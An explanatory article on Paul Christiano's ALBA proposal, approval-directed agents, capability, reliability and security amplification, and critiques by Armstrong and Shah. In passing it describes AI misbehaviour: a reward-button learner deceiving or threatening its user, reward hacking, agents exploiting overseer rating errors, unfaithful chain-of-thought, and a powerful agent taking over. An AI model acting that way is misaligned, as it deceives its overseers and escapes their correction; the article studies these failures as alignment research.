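# ALBA and capability amplification: Paul Christiano's 2016 proposals and the origins of iterated distillation and amplification

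## The aim: aligned AI that can compete with unaligned AI

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a proposed method for training AI systems that are more capable than people while keeping them aligned with what people want. The researcher Paul Christiano developed it in a series of blog posts. A person trains a weak AI system, the person and the system together train a stronger one, and the cycle repeats. Christiano published the first full version, called ALBA, in February 2016. That October he described the general problem behind it, which he named capability amplification. By 2018 the scheme had its current name.

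Christiano required AI built with his scheme to be safe and also about as cheap and capable as the best AI anyone could build while ignoring safety. This was an unusual standard, and many of the odder features of the 2016 proposals follow from the second requirement.

When he started the blog, Christiano was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. He finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and then worked on alignment at OpenAI, according to an interview by Filan (2021). In *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, he described the posts as "Speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, supported the work through a $10 million programme funded by Elon Musk. The programme's first round was in 2015, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. Christiano received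 $50,000 for a project summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023). He would study systems that act as a human operator would have acted, without the operator needing to be present. He expected two difficulties. The system might predict the operator wrongly, and the operator might face domains too complex to reason about unaided. ALBA mostly addresses the second difficulty.

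Christiano called his subject "AI control". Researchers now call it "alignment", and mostly use "control" for measures that limit the harm an untrustworthy system can do. In *Scalable AI control*, a post that survives as a copy from Arbital, a former website for explanatory articles, he defined the problem as getting AI systems to do what we want "to the best of their abilities". He then restated it as narrowing the gap between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can serve other values. Because this definition is comparative, building a harmless but useless machine would not narrow the gap.

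### Proxies and approval

Most of the posts concern systems that learn from feedback. A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, such as a chess position to a move. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with high rewards more frequent. Somebody has to supply that reward, and it has to be something a computer can register, such as a score, a sale or a button press.

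What people want is rarely of that kind, so designers use a proxy. With a weak learner this may do little harm, because the easiest way to raise the proxy is often to do the job. A stronger learner can find ways to raise the proxy without doing the job. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, attributed two problems to a wrong objective: side effects, which are damage the objective doesn't account for, and reward hacking, in which the system collects reward in a way nobody intended. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) still gave the failure of easy-to-specify proxies as its motivation.

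Christiano proposed his first alternative in an early post, *Approval directed agents*, also on Arbital. He imagined a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur differs from a goal-directed agent in that he has no outcome of his own to pursue.

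Christiano's main argument for this design was that it fails gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly too, but Hugh can notice and correct this. By contrast, a goal-directed system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake, because correction would interfere with that goal.

The ratings still need to reflect how much is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives, say, 0.999 for staying put when the bridge would have held, and still gives 0 for driving onto a bridge that falls, staying put has the higher expected rating.

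A harder limit is that an action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so Arthur's decisions can be only as good as the less capable of the two allows. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if they aren't. An agent therefore needs an overseer who surpasses people if it is to surpass them itself, and it is not obvious where to find one.

Christiano made several suggestions. Because Arthur only predicts the ratings, the imagined Hugh can spend far longer on each decision than a real person could, with help from assistants and powerful computers. Hugh can also rate small steps, such as which branch of a chess game to explore next, so that billions of sensible judgments together produce better play than his own. Finally, Arthur can advise Hugh or oversee a more powerful successor, an idea that is an early form of ALBA.

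Christiano was "cautiously optimistic" that such agents could be as useful as goal-directed ones. He was less sure that anyone could build a clever one without goal-directed behaviour arising inside it, for instance in the part that predicts Hugh's ratings. He thought this was probably the most important question to follow up.

### Scalability

Christiano called a control technique scalable if it will keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems become more capable in foreseeable ways, through faster computers, better optimisation and richer classes of model. *Scalable AI control* gives a simple test for reinforcement learning, which is whether the technique would still work if the learner were replaced with an ideal one that always picks the output that earns the most reward. Christiano credited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley,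 with a similar way of thinking.

Christiano's first failing example is a reward button. A user asks a reinforcement learner to do things and presses the button when it succeeds. Christiano thought this method worked well for the systems of the time. But if the learner became a world-class party planner, the user could no longer tell an excellent plan from one that only looked excellent, so the learner would produce the second kind. Since its reward depends only on the button, it might also deceive or threaten the user to get the button pressed. It would still be very good at securing its own supply of reward, so the gap described in Christiano's definition would appear.

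The other example is a car that copies human driving. A computer records sensor readings and an expert driver's actions, and a model learns to predict the actions from the readings. Because people take hundreds of milliseconds to respond to brake lights, the car does too. Better learning algorithms only make the copy more exact. A rival who specifies the goal instead (no crashes, a smooth ride, a quick arrival) gets a better driver with every advance. The copying car fails the test because its driving falls behind the rival's, even though it never acts against anyone's interests.

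Christiano guessed that doing nothing at all would turn out fine, so none of this was a forecast of disaster. He compared himself to an engineer designing safety features for a car that is still on the drawing board. It makes no sense to tell that engineer that the finished car will surely include all reasonable precautions, because the engineer's job is to think of them.

Scalability also gave Christiano a reason to experiment early. In Arbital's *A possible stance for AI control research*, he argued for methods that researchers can try on existing systems. He reasoned that if the problem is decades away, a larger and better-informed community will do most of the work, so present work matters most if the problem comes soon. He acknowledged the obvious objection that anyone who had reasoned this way in the past would have worked on expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules),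 with little to show for it today. He replied that this sounded no worse than a ten-year head start on abstract foundations, since later researchers could easily have made up those ten years, and admitted that he could not identify the root of the disagreement. His approach has proved more relevant than he expected, because today's language models descend directly from the techniques of that time, which he doubted would by themselves give rise to the problem.

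### What "competitive" means

The copying car example shows why safety alone did not satisfy Christiano, and by 2017 he had made the requirement of efficiency explicit. *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017), a set of slides from January that reuses the post's title, compares two systems. The "benchmark AI" is the system developers would build from the available ingredients if they cared only about performance. Its "aligned analog" is made from the same ingredients by a method still to be found, which the slides mark with question marks. The analog has to be aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and it has to remain so as the ingredients improve. Each kind of AI is a separate case of the problem. The slides cover one case, reinforcement learning without a model of the world, where the missing piece is the reward function.

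A month later, in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano (2017) listed competitiveness alongside scalability and security, which he defined as working even under adversarial conditions. He remarked that developers can easily avoid unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so the question is how much they have to give up. Ideally, alignment should need no extra engineering for each new domain and little extra data or computation, and it should rule out no technique that developers might want to use. He let *R* be the resources spent on AI and *A*(*R*) the part spent on alignment, including both research and the overhead of running the systems. The strategy succeeds if *A*(*R*)/*R* falls towards zero as the systems become more powerful.

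An overhead passes this test if it is fixed or grows like the square root of *R*. An overhead that stays at 1% fails, although Christiano had earlier said that a technique which made deployment 1% harder "would seem great". The criterion is lax about early overhead. A method that uses half of all resources for the next ten years can still pass if the share shrinks afterwards, even though the contest may be over by then.

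*An unaligned benchmark* (2018) returns to this comparison by describing a concrete design that aligned AI would have to compete with. The system learns to predict the consequences of its actions, learns from human ratings which consequences people like, and searches for actions whose predicted consequences score well. Christiano asks where such a system would go wrong and whether a safer variant could match it. Critics can check a comparison with a specific design more easily than a general promise of efficiency.

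*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness that had shared one word. A method is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing the whole lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system would do the work that people want advanced AI for. The copying car may well be cheap to train, but it fails on performance. A method that needs a panel of experts to judge every training example could perform well but be too expensive to train. For ALBA, the cost of running the finished agent is likewise separate from the cost of training the agents that lead up to it. Hubinger's standard for training is looser than Christiano's because it lets a team give up part of its lead.

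### Is the demand reasonable?

Christiano's practical argument is that if alignment makes AI less efficient, the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Preventing that takes rules that bind everyone. Such rules are already difficult within one country, he wrote, and harder between countries, because a less careful country may overtake one that holds its industry back. He expected society to accept some loss of efficiency, and thought each reduction in that loss would make the political problem easier.

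A safety method that makes every system more expensive or less capable puts developers at a disadvantage for as long as they use it, and a rival who does without it gains ground with each new system. A one-time delay matters less to this argument, because a developer with a comfortable lead could postpone one training run by a few weeks for safety and still be ahead.

He also argues that aiming for almost no loss of competitiveness removes a temptation to self-deception. Researchers can often see that a method is uncompetitive, for instance because it forbids some useful technique, but it is very hard to tell by how much. If they allow themselves "some" loss, they will tend to decide that it is probably tolerable.

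Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, was unconvinced when the AI Alignment Forum republished *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* in January 2019. The requirements seemed to him very hard to meet and not strictly necessary for a good outcome. Christiano planned to aim for conditions known to be sufficient, and to weaken them only if he found a fundamental obstacle. Shah doubted that anyone would recognise such an obstacle. Researchers might spend years on an impossible robustness guarantee without ever proving it impossible, while ordinary systems turned out to be robust enough to avoid catastrophe. Conceptual thinking seemed to him the main way to find an obstacle, and he was pessimistic about it. He wrote that theory and experiments can build intuitions about what is hard, but he thought neither was likely to show firmly that an obstacle is fundamental.

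Christiano had partly answered this in advance. He gave a significant probability to the goals being feasible, or nearly so, and thought that if they were impossible, clearly understanding why would help society prepare institutions to cope. That is a reason to value an impossibility result, but it doesn't show that one would turn up, which Shah disputed.

The objection most weakens the argument from self-deception, because researchers learn little from failing to meet a strict standard if failure looks the same whether the goal is impossible or merely difficult. It weakens the argument from rivalry less. Shah's example concerns security, where falling short may leave nothing anyone can rely on, whereas an alignment method that gets halfway to competitive still halves the sacrifice that governments and companies have to agree to make. But that is a reason to reduce the sacrifice, not to treat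 zero as special. If a method with a 10% overhead that researchers couldn't reduce were ready in time, the rivalry argument would support using it and trying to get the rest of the industry to do the same.

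## How ALBA was meant to work, and where its safety argument fails

Christiano published *ALBA: An explicit proposal for aligned AI* on 23 February 2016. It addressed a problem with approval-directed agents, which can surpass people only if their overseers do. In ALBA, a human is the first overseer, and each later overseer is a computation built from the previous agent. ALBA also uses a reinforcement learning algorithm as a black box, so developers could swap in better algorithms as they appeared, which Christiano required for scalability.

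### The chain of agents and overseers

The overseers are B⁰, B¹, B² and so on, and the agents are A¹, A² and so on. B⁰ is the human user. The process has four steps:

1. B⁰ rates the actions of a learner, A¹, and the learning algorithm adjusts A¹ towards actions with high ratings. The developers throttle A¹, meaning that they hold its capability below its overseer's, for instance by using a small network.
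2. The developers build B¹ by running A¹ many times as the controller of a larger computation. A¹ makes every small decision in it, such as which question to look into next. B¹ is much slower than A¹ but should have better judgment.
3. B¹ takes over the human's job and rates A², which can be more capable than A¹ because its overseer is. Running A² many times gives B², which rates A³, and so on.
4. After N rounds, the last agent, Aᴺ, acts in the world.

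Researchers now call building each B "amplification" and training each A "distillation". The throttle loosens from one level to the next, and it must be gone by the last level for Aᴺ to compete with unaligned AI.

Each agent learns to maximise the rating of its next action, not the total of its future ratings, so any foresight has to come from the overseer.

### Annotated functional programming

Step 2 does not specify the larger computation. Christiano's candidate was annotated functional programming, a simple programming language in which the agent decides what to do at each step.

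A *term* is a piece of text with gaps that other terms fill, so one term can stand for something very large, such as a contract or a library. A *view* shows the agent the top layers of a term and leaves the rest as labels the agent can open. The agent keeps a few views at a time in *registers*, storage slots like those in a processor. At each step it can open a label, build a new term from terms it already has, ask a *sub-query* or return an answer. A sub-query starts a fresh run of the same agent, given only that question.

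Suppose the question is which of two leases costs less over three years. The first run receives the question with both contracts closed, and poses a sub-query about the total cost of lease 1. A fresh run opens that contract to its headings, then opens the payment clause, finds a rent of £900 a month and returns £32,400. Another run finds that lease 2 costs £800 a month plus a fee of £4,000, and returns £32,800. The first run compares the figures and answers "lease 1". No run reads both contracts, and every decision is small enough for an agent far less capable than a lawyer.

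The overseer has to be able to judge each of these steps separately, for example whether it was sensible to ask for the total cost of lease 1 given what is in the registers. If the overseer rated only final answers, the learner could settle on any sequence of steps that led to highly rated answers, including sequences nobody understood. Each rating would also require somebody to finish a long computation. But when the overseer rates single steps, a step that helps for reasons the overseer can't see gets a low rating, so the agent won't take it.

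Some actions are hard to judge this way. *ALBA requires incremental design of good long-term memory systems* describes a system that stores information for future episodes, such as a photograph from a robot's sensors. The value of saving the photograph depends on what somebody will need later, so the overseer has to know which information is worth storing. As the title implies, the operators would have to design good memory systems as they went along, which demands much more than rating actions.

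### What the oversight costs

An overseer that runs an agent many times for each judgment uses too much compute to rate every run. Suppose that one rating takes as much compute as 1,000 runs of the agent in training. If the overseer rates a share *f* of the runs, training takes 1 + 1,000*f* times as much compute as the runs alone. Rating every run multiplies the compute by about a thousand, rating one run in 1,000 doubles it, and rating one in 10,000 adds a tenth.

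ALBA therefore depends on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the learner sees its true reward in only a small share of cases but has to do well in all of them. One way to do this is to train a model on the cases with known rewards to predict the missing ones. The cases without rewards are still useful, because the learner can use them to learn how its environment works.

The danger is that the predicted rating becomes one more proxy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared four months after ALBA, illustrated this with a cleaning robot. The robot may learn that the user's visible reaction to a room usually predicts the true reward, and rely on that reaction when no true reward is available. If it then hid the mess under a rug, the reaction would no longer predict the true reward. A robot that simply maximised good reactions would still have a reason to hide the mess,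 but one that had learned to treat the reaction as evidence of the true reward would not.

The efficiency argument holds only if learning from rare ratings works about as well as learning from constant ones. Some encouraging evidence came a year later in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. But rating 1% of runs at the prices above would still multiply the cost of training by eleven. A person could also see at a glance whether an agent was doing well at these tasks, while ALBA's later overseers would have much harder behaviour to judge.

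Training a fast agent at every level also keeps the work from multiplying. If each level made 1,000 calls to the level below, with no trained agents in between and a human at the bottom, a single judgment by B³ would take a billion human decisions. With a trained agent at each level, it takes 1,000 runs of A³. If each agent takes half as many resources to train as the next, training all the earlier ones together takes fewer than training the last. The finished Aᴺ then runs on its own, using about as much computation as an ordinary agent of the same size.

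### The two lemmas

Christiano argues for safety by induction along the chain, using an informal standard, "aligned at capacity *c*". An agent meets the standard if it serves the user as well as an ideally motivated system of capacity *c* would with the same information. A weak agent can meet it and still make many mistakes, if a well-meaning agent of the same ability would do no better.

Let *a*ₙ be the capacity of Aⁿ and *b*ₙ the capacity of Bⁿ. The induction rests on two claims:

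- **Bootstrapping Lemma:** if Aⁿ is aligned at capacity *a*ₙ, then Bⁿ is aligned at some higher capacity *b*ₙ.
- **Oversight Lemma:** if Bⁿ⁻¹ is aligned at capacity *b*ₙ₋₁, and *a*ₙ is lower than *b*ₙ₋₁, then an agent Aⁿ trained on its ratings is aligned at capacity *a*ₙ.

The human, B⁰, counts as aligned at human capacity. By the Oversight Lemma, A¹ is aligned at a somewhat lower capacity. By the Bootstrapping Lemma, B¹ is aligned at a higher capacity than A¹, so A² can be more capable than A¹. Repeating the two steps eventually produces Aᴺ. Since A¹ is weaker than the human, running it many times has to produce a B¹ that is more capable than the human, or the chain never gets past human level.

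Christiano had informal arguments for the lemmas, not proofs. For the Bootstrapping Lemma, he argued that if the agent making each small decision is trying to help, the whole computation should help too. He returned to this claim in October, along with the worry that small errors grow from level to level.

The argument for the Oversight Lemma is by contradiction. Suppose Aⁿ serves the user worse than an ideally motivated agent of the same capacity would. Then Aⁿ could have taken a better action. Bⁿ⁻¹ is more capable than Aⁿ, so it should identify that action as better and rate it higher. But if Aⁿ gets as much reward as it can, it would have taken that action, which contradicts the supposition.

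### Why a smarter overseer is not enough

Christiano pointed out the gap in this argument. Greater capacity may make the overseer's ratings very accurate overall, but the argument holds only if the rating is accurate for the action the agent picks. Since the agent picks whatever has the highest rating, it selects for actions that the overseer overrates.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 actions to choose from. The overseer rates 999 of them correctly, and the best of these is worth 0.8. The remaining action is worth 0.1, but the overseer rates it 0.95. The overseer's average error is less than a thousandth of a point, which is excellent by most measures. An agent that chose at random would take the overrated action one time in a thousand, but an agent that maximises its rating takes it every time, so the user gets 0.1 when 0.8 was available.

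Limiting how many actions the agent can examine helps a little. If it can examine only 100, picked at random, it finds the overrated one a tenth of the time. But a better learner examines more actions, so the result gets worse as the algorithm improves, and ALBA fails Christiano's own test of scalability.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a condition that would close the gap. Let U(*y*) be the true value of an action *y*, and B(*y*) the overseer's rating of it. B(*y*) must be an efficient estimate of U(*y*) relative to the agent A, which means roughly that A cannot predict which way the rating is wrong. A's expected values of B(*y*) and U(*y*) are then equal for every action, so from A's perspective maximising one is the same as maximising the other. If A cannot know that the last of the 1,000 actions is overrated, taking it is an honest mistake, which an ideally motivated agent might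 well make too by deferring to its overseer. The Oversight Lemma fails when A can know that the action is overrated.

This condition is hard to meet even when the overseer is smarter than the agent, because the agent has information about its action that the overseer lacks. Suppose A is asked to write an original short story and copies an obscure one. B may be a much better judge of fiction and still fail to recognise the source, because B would have to search through everything A might have read to find the one text A remembered.

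Christiano proposed to fix this with informed oversight, in which the overseer knows enough of what the agent knows to judge its actions correctly. The overseer might inspect the agent's internal workings, or the agent might supply evidence along with its action. In the story example, B would find out that A had drawn on a particular text and would lower the rating. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 paper by Jessica Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes informed oversight among eight research topics. It describes the problem as how to train a system to take actions that help an intelligent overseer assess its performance accurately.

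Training pushes the agent to supply whatever evidence raises its rating, and a persuasive false account can do that as well as a true one unless the overseer has something to check it against. The overseer could easily read the reasoning that a language model writes out before answering, but that may not be a reliable check. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that models are sometimes confident of an answer long before the text reveals it, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that monitoring this reasoning will get harder as models become more intelligent.

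The repair remains a research goal. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) starts from the same principle, that it would be enough for overseers to know everything the AI "knew" when it produced its outputs and to be right whenever they endorsed them. Its oversight work has the less ambitious aim of achieving this for one input and output at a time, with the AI helping to make its reasons understandable. Even that addresses only flaws in the objective that designers specify, such as the reward. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from correct rewards and pursue it in unfamiliar situations, and better ratings of its past actions may not reveal this.

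### Armstrong's objection

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, criticized the concept of alignment on which both lemmas rest. In *ALBA: can you be "aligned" at increased "capacity"?* he called the proposal good in practice but flawed in principle. He thought that "aligned" had no meaning apart from capacity, in which case it makes no sense to speak of an agent that gains capacity and stays aligned.

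In Armstrong's example, a reward function *r* matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in a few unusual ones that people have thought of. The human trains A¹ on an approximation of *r*, B¹ trains A² on another, and at best the approximations get closer to *r*. Eventually some agent is powerful enough to take over, and its overseer fully agrees with the takeover because the two share an objective. The agent then pushes the world into extraordinary circumstances, where it keeps maximising *r* even though *r* no longer matches what people want. This happens without any agent's goal drifting. Armstrong wrote that in one sense the last agent went out of alignment, but in another sense the first one did, because its reward was only good for a limited range of situations.

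Christiano agreed that his abstractions were a likely place for the whole approach to break down, but he thought this objection failed if "aligned at capacity *c*" was read as "trying its best to do what we want". If it is clear to humans that maximising *r* would be worse for them than keeping meaningful control, then an overseer that chooses *r* for its successor is already failing to do what they want. An overseer that is trying its best might still choose badly because it doesn't know how to specify "leave humans in control", or because it is worse than people at something important. Christiano regarded those as separate problems to consider one by one. He added that "benign" would probably be a more useful concept than "aligned at capacity *c*", though it too was very informal.

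Another participant thought that Armstrong had misdescribed ALBA. Amplification is meant to produce better feedback than the human could give, including feedback about stranger situations, so the approximations need not stop at *r*. And because each agent maximises only its next rating, it can plan no better than its overseer's ratings allow. An agent whose overseers understood only ordinary life should therefore be too incompetent outside it to take over the world. This is a good answer to Armstrong's example as he told it, but a weaker one to a further comment, that the reward would usually conflict with human interests in ways nobody notices until the effects arrive. An overseer can be competent enough to plan for those effects and still misjudge how people will feel about them.

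Armstrong also asked whether establishing what humans really want, in every circumstance, was any easier than assuming that the first AI has the right values. Christiano replied that he didn't know what Armstrong wanted even in mundane circumstances, but could easily describe a state of mind in which he was trying his best to help Armstrong get it. He compared this to a system that learns from labelled examples, which he said is basically trying to do what its trainer wants, though it may be incompetent and "may generalize catastrophically to unseen situations". Armstrong answered that this probably summed up his whole objection.

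Christiano saw catastrophic generalisation as a general problem of making machine learning reliable, since an agent trained on a perfectly correct reward could fail in the same way. He thought researchers could separate it from the problem ALBA addresses, which is how to get good rewards. Armstrong disagreed. He said ALBA seemed needlessly complicated if nothing was wrong with the reward, but something like it might help to fix the reward if something was wrong, which was why he liked ALBA better in practice.

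Christiano's division of labour is reasonable, and his reply shows that one can describe an agent's motives without first specifying its abilities. But he also said he meant "aligned" to hold for every input, and good ratings alone can't ensure that. The Oversight Lemma is a claim about how the trained agent behaves, so it must also assume that an agent trained on good ratings will act well in situations it never encountered in training. The induction needs this assumption again at each of its N levels, even if nobody chooses inputs maliciously.

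## Capability amplification: turning a weak policy into a stronger one

ALBA's Bootstrapping Lemma depends on turning an aligned agent into a more capable overseer that is still aligned. Christiano treated this step as a separate problem in *Capability amplification*, which he posted on 2 October 2016 and republished in 2019. He had previously called the process "bootstrapping" or "policy amplification", but decided both terms were too broad, because people use "bootstrapping" for many things and a policy can improve in ways other than becoming more capable.

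Christiano began with the problem that it is hard to say what a powerful AI system ought to do. Imitation and human approval both tie the system to human ability, a simple goal leaves out almost everything else people care about, and fully stating people's goals would be a massive project. He proposed to define an improvement instead. If developers had a dependable way to turn one policy into a slightly better one, they could repeat it many times without first having to define a good policy. The main alternative was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour, and he expected that to need something like amplification anyway.

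### From A to A⁺

Capability amplification starts with a policy A that answers questions. Someone receives a question Q, a working copy of A and a time limit, and may use A and any other tools to find an answer. Their answer when time runs out is A⁺(Q), and A⁺ is the amplification of A.

Christiano's example is the question of whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. When asked directly, A answers that it doesn't know. The person then asks A how to quantify solubility, and A answers that it is measured by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person asks how much salt and how much sugar dissolve in a litre of water, gets the answers 360 grams and 2 kilograms, and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. A could supply each fact, but the person had to choose which facts to ask for and compare them.

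In the general version, A⁺ responds to a sequence of observations, and the process that implements it may run any number of copies of A. For concreteness, Christiano assumed that A takes one second to run and A⁺ has a day, which is enough for 86,400 consecutive runs of A and many more in parallel.

The problem looks easier than building an aligned AI from scratch, because developers start with a policy only slightly weaker than the one they want and can take a day to do what A does in a second. Rohin Shah doubted that the starting policy helps much by itself. If people could efficiently strengthen any weak policy, he wrote, they could start with a randomly initialized neural network and repeat the process until they had solved the full problem. He found the extra time more promising, since a person who could think for long enough might well become superhuman by current standards. But amplification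 also requires the thinking to follow a particular structure.

### Reachability and obstructions

Christiano judged a method of amplification by the policies it can reach. Let 𝒜 be the class of policies that developers can run efficiently, for example all those that fit in a ten-layer neural network. A ⪰ B means that people would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation likely to arise in practice. A policy C is *reachable* from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, where A⁺ is the amplified version of A, or if C is reachable from some policy B in 𝒜 that is itself reachable from A.

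The chain returns to 𝒜 at every step because A⁺ is too slow to use. Training replaces A⁺ with a fast policy that may be somewhat worse, and that policy is then amplified. The chain starts with the empty policy, ∅, which does nothing, so ∅⁺ is whatever people can put together from scratch in a day. Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from ∅.

An *obstruction* divides 𝒜 into a lower part, 𝓛, and an upper part, 𝓗, such that amplifying a policy in 𝓛 never produces one as good as any policy in 𝓗. Suppose each policy can answer every question up to some level of difficulty, and amplification raises that level by 2 but never past 10. Repeated amplification from level 0 reaches 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, then stops. The policies up to level 10 form 𝓛, and the rest form 𝓗. Christiano wanted researchers to look for better methods and for obstructions at the same time, until the two met. They could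 then ask whether anyone can sensibly define good behaviour for the policies in 𝓗.

Christiano could demonstrate one obstruction. Suppose his brain contains a random function *f* that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every string of bits, and the only way to learn a value is to read him the string, one bit per second, and hear his answer. If amplification lasts N seconds, nobody can read him more than N bits in one session. Let 𝓛 be the set of policies that can be built from the values of *f* on strings of at most N bits. Amplifying a policy in 𝓛 can draw only on what the policy already contains of *f* and what Christiano can supply in N seconds, so it can't determine the value for a string of N + 1 bits. Further rounds don't help, because each has the same time limit.

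Whether this matters depends on what *f* encodes. If *f* is only noise, any other noise would work as well. If it encodes how to make accurate predictions, a rival whose policy includes *f* may win. It might also encode facts about human values that take longer than a day to learn. Christiano thought an agent without those facts could still understand that people want nothing terrible to happen, want to stay in control and don't want their agent to fall behind its competitors, and that it could learn the rest later. He accepted that such an agent might do terrible things in the short term unless it was especially conservative, but didn't consider this catastrophic. One reader disagreed, because computers think so much faster than people that formal control might mean little.

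Another reader, Chris Leong, found a weakness in the definition of reachability. The worse of two policies may be the better starting point for amplification. The definition requires only that a suitable chain of policies exist, so developers would also need a way to find the right policy at each step, which Leong thought was intractable.

### From a single hint to a shared memory

Christiano described several ways to organise copies of A, each more general than the last. In the simplest, one copy reads the observation and writes a hint, and a second copy, called the leader, reads the observation and the hint and then acts. The pair has twice as long to think as A alone, and even a mediocre hint is probably better than none.

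In the next version, the leader can create, question and copy sub-agents. Christiano then let the sub-agents create their own sub-agents. Messages between agents can include pointers to other agents as well as words, so an agent can pass on something too large to write out by pointing to an agent that can answer questions about it.

The most general version, universal amplification, adds a large external memory. Any agent can run a program on its contents and see the result, and the leader can tell the system to output whatever action a program returns. This makes the system much more powerful, but it also allows the system to output an action that no agent has examined.

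### What a crowd of one-day workers can do

Repeating amplification without any training in between produces an organisation of people who each work for one day, and its size grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Let H be what a person with every tool except A does in a day. ∅⁺ consists only of calls to H. ∅⁺⁺ consists of calls to H and to ∅⁺, and replacing each call to ∅⁺ with the calls inside it leaves only calls to H. The same substitution works at every later round.

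Under some simple mathematical assumptions, the sequence converges to a fixed point, Ω, which further amplification leaves unchanged. Christiano called Ω very similar to HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an idealised human who can question copies of themselves, each of which can question further copies, without limit. Nobody could compute Ω, but if Ω can't do a task, repeating the same amplification method will never produce a policy that can.

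This lets researchers look for limits without building any AI. If they can't find a way for one-day workers to accomplish a task together, they can't devise an amplification method that accomplishes it either. Christiano's hard case is writing a very good textbook on general relativity with workers who have never encountered calculus. The natural approach is for at least one of them to learn the theory, but that may be impossible in a day, whatever they read. The group would then have to understand the theory collectively, even though no member does, and still write individual sentences that explain it correctly.

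Christiano didn't prove that the group must fail, so the textbook is only a possible obstruction. He suggested studying smaller versions with real people, who might each work for an hour on concepts slightly too complicated for any one of them. He still had this worry in 2018, when he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. The first possible dealbreaker listed in *Prize for probable problems* (2018) is that some parts of thinking are too big to learn safely from a human and impossible to break up safely.

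### Errors that multiply

Even if a task divides into small pieces, a larger computation has more chances to go wrong. Suppose each result needs 100 calls to the weaker agent, each call independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and any failed call spoils the result. The amplified agent then fails about 1% of the time (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰). If training reproduces that agent exactly and developers amplify it again, the failure rate rises to about 63%. After a third amplification, the system fails almost every time.

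These assumptions are pessimistic, because in practice agents would catch some mistakes and others wouldn't matter. But Christiano was concerned about a worse kind of failure, in which an agent has a small probability ε of behaving like an adversary. He called the task of lowering ε *reliability amplification*. Agents that learn from ratings already have some protection that agents trained to imitate the overseer lack. If the overseer fails 1% of the time, the expected rating of an action changes by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a terrible action still gets a low rating.

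On 20 October 2016 Christiano proposed a remedy based on the old engineering trick of computing a result three times and taking the majority. Three copies of the agent talk for a while, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If each copy goes bad with probability ε, the probability that two or more do is about 3ε², or 0.03% when ε is 1%. A single bad copy is much more likely, and in that case the vote helps only if the two good copies recognise good proposals more often than chance. If they always recognise them, the failure rate falls from ε to about 3ε².

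Whether this is enough depends on the starting failure rate. In the example above, a vote after the first level cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.03%, which is three times the starting rate of 0.01%, so errors keep growing from level to level. If each call fails only 0.001% of the time, 100 calls spoil the result 0.1% of the time, and the vote cuts this to 0.0003%. That is below the starting rate, so reliability improves at every level. But voting reduces capability, because the agents use time for arguing that they could have used for the task. Christiano hoped amplification would add more capability than voting removed, which he called quite plausible but "definitely not a sure thing".

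The copies must also be able to recognise each other's good answers. If they can't, and the agent picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, voting never gets the failure rate below 1%. Their abilities must be roughly equal too, since two humans who deliberate with a malicious superintelligence will probably lose. In a long task, the copies need a shared plan; otherwise, choosing one copy's first move commits the others to a strategy they can't continue. Christiano thought that if reliability amplification didn't work well, cascading failures could be fatal to any attempt to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

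### Inputs that defeat every copy

Voting doesn't help against an input that makes every copy fail. People are vulnerable to such inputs, including tricks, threats and bad arguments they find convincing, and an agent trained on their judgment is likely to inherit these vulnerabilities. Christiano called the task of making bad inputs harder to find *security amplification*. He cared more about how hard they are to find than how many exist, because if finding one is hard enough, nobody will encounter one in practice.

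Christiano proposed meta-execution, which develops the annotated functional programming of ALBA. He wrote in a follow-up, *Universality and security amplification*, that the system can potentially answer a question without any individual agent having to consider anything as complex as the question itself. Suppose an agent A fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, a separate copy of A reads each word and answers questions about it. The copy that handles the sentence sees only that it has a list of words, and asks questions to work out that the sentence denies something. No copy has to see the whole phrase. An attacker would have to get the agents to produce the phrase themselves, which the agents can make harder by behaving partly at random.

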